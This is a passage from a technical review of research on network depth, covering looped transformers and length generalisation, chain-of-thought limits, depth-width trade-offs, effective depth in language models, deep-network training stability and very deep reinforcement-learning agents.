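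Matching the number of loops to the number of moves was not enough for the network to handle longer sequences. Training on the final answer alone doesn't specify how much each loop should do, so the network can learn a method that covers 16 moves but doesn't extend naturally to more. Training loop $k$ to produce the state after $k$ moves meant that each loop had to apply one move. Rescaling the representations to a constant size stopped them drifting as the loops continued. A version with 48 separate layers was at chance by 64 moves, so extra depth without repetition didn't help.

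Real data rarely come with labels for every step, so Wang and colleagues also trained the model to match its own answers on shortened versions of each problem. It reached 85% accuracy at 256 moves. On the task with five boxes to name, some models trained this way did well at 256 moves but fell to chance at 512, apparently because the positions were unfamiliar. A little extra training with stretched position numbers restored their accuracy, in one case to 99.7%.

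The method depends on the task having a natural order of steps. In tests of whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, no version generalised beyond about 3.5 times the training length. Larger models also gave inconsistent results. Three runs with a seven-billion-parameter model differed widely, averaging 81% at 256 moves with at least one perfect run.

### Why repetition eventually breaks down

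Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internal workings of small looped transformers trained only on final answers. One task was to follow a chain of relations between entities, such as from a person to an employer to a city. The training chains had up to 11 steps. One model ran one loop per input token. It stored the current entity in one place and applied the next relation in each loop, and this still worked on somewhat longer chains. On inputs of 20 tokens, the model was right 94% of the time at step 14.

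On inputs of 30 tokens, the same model got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. Before each of these steps, the researchers then inserted the representation of the current entity from a 20-token version of the same problem, and accuracy rose to 83.6%. The relations were the same in both versions, so the longer input had evidently damaged the representation that the loop was updating.

The models also rarely recovered from mistakes. If each step goes wrong with probability $h$ and the model never corrects a mistake, the probability of completing $K$ steps correctly is $(1-h)^K$. With a 1% error rate, the chance of success is 37% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 512. To get 95.5% of 512-step problems right, a model could make an error no more than about once in 11,000 steps.

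Liang and colleagues also studied a model trained with a random number of loops, between two and eight, regardless of input length. It generalised to longer chains in three of six versions of the task, whereas the model with loops tied to input length did so in all six. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop count, because the models also differed in other ways. For instance, only the model with loops tied to input length received the original input again in every loop.

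A model can answer a longer problem correctly without following every step. In another of their tasks, each step multiplies the current number by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by $M$. With $M = 50$, two consecutive steps that multiply by 10 give 11 whatever the number was before, so a model can ignore all earlier steps. When $M$ is prime, only multiplying by a multiple of $M$ makes the earlier steps irrelevant, and both models failed more often.

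Running too many loops can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy at 512 swaps fell almost to zero within a few extra loops. They trained the model to signal when it had finished, which gave 92.9% accuracy, close to the 93.2% that the same models reached when run for the correct number of loops.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out why extra loops first help and then hurt in a simplified transformer that decides which points of a graph are connected. Each loop triples the distance that information has travelled. After $t$ loops, the model multiplies the information about the graph by

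$$\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}.$$

Training makes $\gamma$ slightly less than 1 to compensate for connections that the model can't fully trace in its training loops. If $\gamma = 0.999$, the factor is 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. By then the model has lost most of the information about the graph and begins to classify unconnected points as connected. A model trained with three loops on paths of four points solved paths of 16 points perfectly with six loops, but failed with too few or too many. The simplified architecture suits this task unusually well, which probably explains why it succeeded where Wang and colleagues' method did not.

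Large language models with loops usually repeat their layers only a few times. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model that uses two loops. They point out that looping a model $N$ times multiplies its training compute by about $N$, so it should be compared with an unlooped model that takes as much compute to train. Loopie outperformed a 30-billion-parameter model in such a comparison. Because Loopie uses only two loops, this result provides little evidence about whether looping helps a model carry a procedure to much longer problems.

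### Writing the steps down

A language model can also get more sequential steps by writing out its intermediate results, which is called chain-of-thought. The model runs all its layers to produce each token, then reads that token as part of the next input. Writing $T$ tokens therefore allows up to about $T \times L$ stages in sequence instead of $L$. In the cup problem, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap, so that each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap.

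Training a model to write out its steps doesn't guarantee that it can solve longer problems. Wang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to write out the contents of all five boxes after every swap. It scored 100% at 32 swaps, the longest sequence in training, but 35.6% at 64 and 3.1% at 128. At 256 it scored 0.8%, no better than guessing one of the 120 possible arrangements.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It assumes a fixed set of symbols, standard position codes and the same kind of idealised learner as Huang and colleagues. This learner is guaranteed to extend its written steps to any length only on problems in TC⁰, the class that already limits fixed-depth transformers without written steps. Researchers believe that tracking shuffles of five objects is outside this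 class. Chain-of-thought lets a transformer compute more, but doesn't guarantee that it can learn to do so at every length. The theorem doesn't rule out success at longer but limited lengths, such as twice the training length.

Two operations cause much of the difficulty. One is finding the right place in a long input, which is also what makes it hard to copy a list of a's and b's. Giving every item its own label solves this. The other is finding the latest value of something that has changed many times, which resembles finding the last letter before the blanks. Kraus and colleagues solve this by recording changes instead of values. Suppose a switch is initially off, and the record contains "off to on" three times and "on to off" twice. A program that can only count and compare can work out that the switch must now be on. They proved that, with these two methods and an unlimited supply of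 labels, the idealised learner can extend any computation to longer inputs.

They then trained small transformers on problems with up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. Models that recorded changes could solve parity problems at twice the training length, whereas models that wrote ordinary steps failed. On shuffles of five objects, labels alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes improved the results further. These figures come from the best three of seven training runs. Adding labels to the examples in a prompt also generally helped three open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without further training.

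### Deeper nesting

A problem can be long without being deeply nested. To evaluate "p and q and r and s", a reader can work from left to right, keeping one running result. In "p and (q or (r and not s))", the outer operations must wait for the inner ones. Computer programs usually keep track of waiting operations with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Counting brackets is enough to check that they match, but it doesn't record which operation is waiting at each level.

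In *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, Richard (2024) derived a self-attention model that can complete nested parentheses at any depth. But transformers trained on this task by gradient descent needed many examples to do well even at depths close to the training depth, and they failed as the test depth moved further from it.

In 2025, *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* tested general-purpose language models on logical formulas of increasing depth. The models performed poorly on highly nested formulas even after fine-tuning, and neither long chains of thought nor reviewing their own answers solved the problem. Small errors at one level spread to the next. Models trained from scratch on formulas of limited depth generalised only slightly beyond that depth, even with large networks and training sets. Both kinds of model did better when they worked recursively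 through the formula's parsed structure, but they still made mistakes.

Another paper from 2025, *Exploring depth generalization in large language models for solving recursive logic tasks*, divides the work between two models. One finds a part of the expression that is ready to solve, and the other replaces it with its value. For example, 3 + (2 × (4 − 1)) becomes 3 + (2 × 3), then 3 + 6, then 9. Each round is easy, however deeply nested the original expression was. This reduced the loss of accuracy on expressions nested more deeply than those in training.

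These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their failures are not evidence about the limits of current systems. Newer models have proved theorems that require long chains of dependent steps, although theorem proving is not a controlled test of nesting. A model that can run code can also let a programming language keep track of the operations waiting to be completed.

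## Do more layers improve generalisation in practice?

Deeper networks usually perform better, but each added layer also adds parameters. If a 24-layer transformer beats a 12-layer one of the same width, the cause could be its depth or its higher parameter count. To separate the two, researchers have to make the deeper network narrower so that both networks have the same number of parameters.

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, compared versions of the language model T5 with different shapes. They fine-tuned each one to turn statements into questions, such as "the dog can bark" into "can the dog bark?". In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main one. The two rules gave different questions only for test sentences such as "the dog that has eaten can bark". Per added parameter, extra layers raised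 accuracy about three times as much as wider MLPs inside the layers, and about five times as much as wider representations. However, the models still differed in total size.

### Trading width for depth

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, removed this confound by building three families of models with exactly 41, 134 or 374 million parameters each. Within a family, they paid for extra layers by narrowing the MLP in every layer. A transformer layer has about

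$$2dm + 4d^2$$

weights, where $d$ is the width of the representation and $m$ is the width of the MLP. With $d = 768$, for example, 12 layers with $m = 3{,}072$ have as many weights as 24 layers with $m = 768$. Doubling the depth shrinks the MLP to a quarter of its width, not half, because each new layer also needs its own attention weights.

They first trained the models to predict web text. The best depths were 5, 12 and 24 layers for the three model sizes. Single-layer models had 1.6 to 2 times the perplexity of the best ones (a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens). Most of the improvement came from the first few layers. Performance got worse again once the MLP was narrower than the representation, because the MLP had to discard information.

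Next, they fine-tuned the models on tasks that test new combinations of familiar parts. In COGS, the model translates an English sentence into a logical formula. A word such as "hedgehog" might appear in training only as the subject of a sentence and in the test as the object. Deeper models did better, but accuracy levelled off at 4 to 6 layers, whatever the model's size. It levelled off at 2 to 4 layers on GeoQuery, which turns questions about US geography into database queries, and on a version of COGS with simpler formulas. The two versions of COGS cover the same linguistic phenomena, so the models probably needed some of the extra layers on the original to produce its more complicated formulas. On a fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones, the results were less regular, but the deepest models still beat the shallowest.

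Nearly all of the benefit of depth on COGS came from sentences that used familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest of the largest models failed systematically when the sentence structure itself was new, for example when relative clauses were nested more deeply than in training.

Deeper models were also better at predicting text, which might have explained their advantage. Petty and colleagues therefore took earlier versions of the deeper models, saved when their perplexity matched a shallower model's final perplexity, and fine-tuned those. On COGS, the deeper models still generalised better, up to six layers. They also did better when compared at equal in-distribution loss during fine-tuning. This is unusually direct evidence that depth can help with transfer, because the comparisons hold in-distribution performance fixed, much as effective robustness does. However, the results come from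 single training runs, and the web text may have contained some of the "new" combinations, such as sentences about someone seeing a hedgehog.

Deeper models are also slower, because each layer can't start until the previous one has finished. At a fixed number of parameters, training time grew almost linearly with depth, so a shallower model can train on more text in the same time.

### Depth and width in larger models

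Later comparisons used larger models but measured only how well they predict ordinary text. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer one, both with 1.01 billion parameters, and the deeper model was consistently better. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) tested more depths at two nearly constant sizes:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
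| 12 | 2,560 | 1.21 billion | 2.847 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 1.11 billion | 2.821 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 1.08 billion | 2.839 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 1.14 billion | 2.897 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 1.11 billion | 2.978 |
| 16 | 3,840 | 3.23 billion | 2.553 |
| 24 | 3,072 | 3.03 billion | 2.534 |
| 40 | 2,432 | 3.09 billion | 2.519 |
| 56 | 2,176 | 3.03 billion | 2.585 |

The best depth was 24 layers at the smaller size and 40 at the larger one. Small changes from the best depth made little difference, but the 80-layer model had about 17% higher perplexity than the 24-layer one. The two studies are compatible, since 36 layers is close to the best depths in the table and 9 is below all of them.

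*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) estimates that the depth-dependent part of a language model's loss is roughly proportional to one over the number of layers. Going from 20 layers to 40 would halve that part, but the next 20 layers would remove only another sixth of the original amount. Averaging independent noisy estimates reduces mean squared error at the same rate, so this pattern is consistent with most layers making similar estimates that the network averages, rather than each layer building something new on the last.

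For some tasks, trading depth for width hardly affects accuracy. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) divided 100,000 parameters among 1 to 10 layers and found similar accuracy at every depth, though the shallow models ran faster. This is compatible with the depth separations, which concern how the required size grows as problems get larger.

### What the later layers of a language model do

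Some of a deep network's layers may contribute little to its output. The network's effective depth is the number of layers that do work its output depends on, and estimates of it vary with the test used. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied several tests to open language models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school maths problems.

Residual connections add each layer's contribution to a running total called the residual stream. The simplest test is to divide the size of a layer's contribution by the size of the stream it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

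A second test skips one layer and measures how much the contributions of the layers after it change. The change was large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second half. Layers in the second half still affected the model's prediction of the next token about as much as those in the first. But skipping one of them while the model read the first part of a text barely changed its predictions further on, so these layers had apparently computed little that the model would reuse.

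An early read-out, or logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. These predictions started to resemble the final ones around the point where the contributions dropped. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines its next-token probabilities.

They also asked whether deeper models compute anything that shallower ones don't. They trained linear maps to predict the representations in Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those in the 28-layer 1.5B model. If the larger model performed the same computation first and then added new steps, the smaller model's layers should match its first 28 layers. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers.

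The same study also found evidence that the extra layers are useful, since depth predicted the benchmark scores of 132 open models even after controlling for other size-related factors. Csordás and colleagues also describe Petty and colleagues as finding that depth doesn't help compositional generalisation, but this is true only beyond the first few layers or for new sentence structures.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Its score measures how quickly representations become less similar as the distance between layers grows. Even if all $L$ layers added something completely new, the score would be only $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Fifteen of 16 language models scored lower than that, largely because their layers made correlated changes. Two layers that push a representation in similar directions can both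 be necessary, so a low score doesn't mean a model could do without most of its layers.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solved problems by building each step on the last, longer problems should depend on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later computation:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

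If only layers 10 and 20 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 15. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended these tests to models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. They defined the layer at which refinement takes over in three ways. The first is the point where a layer's contribution starts to reinforce the residual stream instead of partly cancelling it. The other two compare the early read-out with the final prediction, marking where the difference between them falls below half its maximum and where their five most likely tokens begin to overlap substantially. The table shows how far through the network each point came, first for HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding,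 and then for problems from AIME, a difficult maths contest.

| Model | Layers | Reinforcement begins | Difference halved | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 61%, 71% | 79%, 86% | 86%, 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 64%, 68% | 93%, 93% | 96%, 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 58%, 65% | 85%, 90% | 96%, 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 69%, 69% | 95%, 92% | 97%, 95% |

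Hu and colleagues conclude that models use roughly the same share of their layers regardless of model size or task difficulty. Models trained to write long chains of thought did not use a larger share, so their better reasoning probably comes from writing more tokens.

The results in the table depend most on the choice of definition. Under the first definition, the share is slightly higher for the contest problems in three of the four models, but the shares for grade-school maths are at least as high. The definitions based on early read-outs can also be unstable, as the authors acknowledge. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second definition gave 75% on HellaSwag and 7% on grade-school maths.

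*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) controlled difficulty more tightly. The models read short stories about family relations, such as "Ann is Bob's sister. Bob is Carl's son", and completed a sentence about how two of the people were related. The number of relations to combine set the difficulty, and the answer was always a single token, so the models couldn't write down intermediate steps.

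In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer appeared in the early read-outs several layers sooner for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The researchers also changed one relation in a story, for instance from "brother" to "father", and then copied the original representation of that word back in at a single layer. Copying it back restores the original answer only if later words have not yet picked up the changed information. In longer stories, this stopped working at earlier layers, so the models began combining information sooner and used more layers to do it.

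The effect was clearest in GPT-2 and Pythia models after fine-tuning all their weights on these stories. Yet these models did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, after training on up to 10. Models in which fine-tuning adjusted only the attention weights kept their accuracy on the longer stories, although they showed less sign of adapting their depth. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses all its layers on the training problems has none left for longer ones. Using more layers on harder problems is therefore not evidence of better transfer. (The longer stories may have contained shortcuts, because the family trees had only three generations.)

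The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The two earlier papers averaged over all the tokens of an answer, including many easy ones, which can hide extra computation on the difficult ones. Gupta and colleagues found that when a model completes "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New York City", the first token typically takes more layers than the later ones. Predictions of punctuation and words such as "the" also settle in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs.

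Training also affects how models use their layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on maths problems, all of them used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a looped transformer, especially when it wasn't trained to predict the text of the questions. That change in training also raised MoEUT's accuracy on one set of problems longer than those in training from 36% to 63%, and an ordinary transformer's from 41% to 48%. Transformers can therefore learn this kind of adaptation, even though large language models lack it.

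### Why very deep networks are hard to train

Gradient descent adjusts an early layer according to how a small change there would affect the output. That effect passes through every later layer, and each one multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only 0.003% of the effect is left after 100 layers, so the early layers hardly learn. If it is 1.1, the effect grows almost 14,000-fold, and the updates are so large that training can break down.

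Residual connections reduce this problem. When a layer computes $x + F(x)$, a change in $x$ reaches the next layer directly as well as through $F$, so it can't vanish just because $F$ responds weakly. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a suitable range by rescaling a representation to a standard size. Most language models normalise the input to each layer's computation but leave the residual stream itself alone:

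$$x^{(t)} = x^{(t-1)} + F\big(\text{Norm}(x^{(t-1)})\big).$$

This arrangement, called pre-norm, makes training more stable but lets the residual stream keep growing. If each layer adds an independent contribution of length 1, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ layers, so the hundredth layer's contribution is only about a tenth as long as the stream. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay penalises large weights. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) explains that the last layers of a very deep pre-norm network pass their input through almost unchanged, and reports controlled experiments in which deeper models used their layers less well. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) adds that the growing activations can destabilise training.

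This growth probably explains part of why later layers in Llama contribute weakly. It doesn't explain why the contribution drops so suddenly in the middle of the network, since $\sqrt{t}$ grows smoothly.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model that divides the normalised input to layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$, so that the stream grows more slowly. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested this and other designs with up to 512 layers. Dividing by $\sqrt{l}$ gave worse results beyond 96 layers, and pre-norm stopped improving after 256. Post-norm, an older design that normalises the stream after each addition, failed to train at 192 layers or more. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, kept improving almost up to 512 layers, though the deepest models were each trained only once. *DepthBench* (2026) found that some other changes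 to the residual connections also kept deep layers distinct, while in the remaining designs they became increasingly alike.

These fixes make more layers usable, but the *LayerRoPE* experiments measured only loss on held-out text, so they don't show whether the extra layers help out of distribution.

### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

Simulated robots show the most striking benefit from great depth. Networks that learn to control them by reinforcement learning typically have two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used up to 1,024, with residual connections and normalisation. The agents had to reach a given goal without demonstrations or a designed reward. One network, the critic, learned which situations tend to follow from which actions by comparing later moments of the same attempt with moments from other attempts.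 Another, the actor, learned to choose actions that the critic rated as likely to lead to the goal.

Networks with up to 64 layers did two to five times as well as 4-layer networks at moving objects with a robot arm, and more than 50 times as well on some tasks with a humanoid body. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 layers it walked there. In a maze, some agents with 256-layer networks learned to vault over the wall.

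Parameter count alone can't explain the gains from adding layers. In three environments, an 8-layer network with 256 units per layer beat the widest 4-layer network tested. In the humanoid task, that wide network had 2,048 units per layer and roughly 35 million parameters, while even a 32-layer network with 256 units per layer has only about 2 million.

Wang and colleagues also tested transfer to unseen pairs of starting points and goals. They trained a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with each goal no more than 3 units from the start, then gave it goals further away on the other side of the wall. With a 4-layer network, it reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the hardest goal. The deeper agents had to some extent joined short routes into longer ones.

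In a similar maze, the 4-layer critic rated positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, even with a wall in between. This shortcut works well in open space. The 64-layer critic's ratings followed the path around the wall.

However, deeper agents also explore better and so collect better training data. To separate this effect from depth's effect on learning, the researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, gathered by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network gathered the data, but both did badly when a 4-layer network gathered it. The test with unseen goals did not include this control, so part of the improvement there may have come from better data.

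The benefit also depended on the training method. Agents trained with standard methods that learn from estimates of future reward gained nothing from more than 4 layers, and some got worse. The same contrastive method improved little with depth when it learned from a fixed data set. Even with residual connections and normalisation, the actor's loss exploded at 1,024 layers, so the largest experiment used 1,024 layers for the critic and 512 for the actor.

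### A different best depth for each picture

Extra layers may also affect how a network organises its computation. Do and colleagues studied this in small networks that each draw one picture, the kind used to study fractured entangled representations. They changed each nonzero weight slightly, one at a time, and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The network's compositional score was the share of weights for which the answer was yes.

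For pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, the researchers tested networks with up to three layers more or fewer than a reference network. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture and fell quickly on both sides of the peak. The structure appeared only after they had repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, so depth alone was not enough. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored zero.

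Their explanation is that a function built from $P$ parts, combined in pairs, needs at least $\log_2(P+1)$ layers, rounded up, so seven parts need at least three layers. Each further layer adds many more ways to fit the picture without reusing parts, so training is less likely to find a solution that does reuse them. In a separate test with three simple stripe patterns, where the formula gives a minimum of two layers, networks with two to four layers did best.

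This evidence does not show that ordinary networks have an ideal depth. The score depends on a vision-language model's judgement, and a weight that hardly affects the picture passes the test as easily as one that changes it meaningfully. The picture experiments also don't test transfer, since each network only has to reproduce one image. The researchers' predictions of the best depth, based on how well an image file compresses, were noisy and could be several layers off. When they trained one network to draw three pictures, the reusable structure disappeared. They attribute this to the pictures needing different depths. If so, any network that has to do more than one job would have the same problem.
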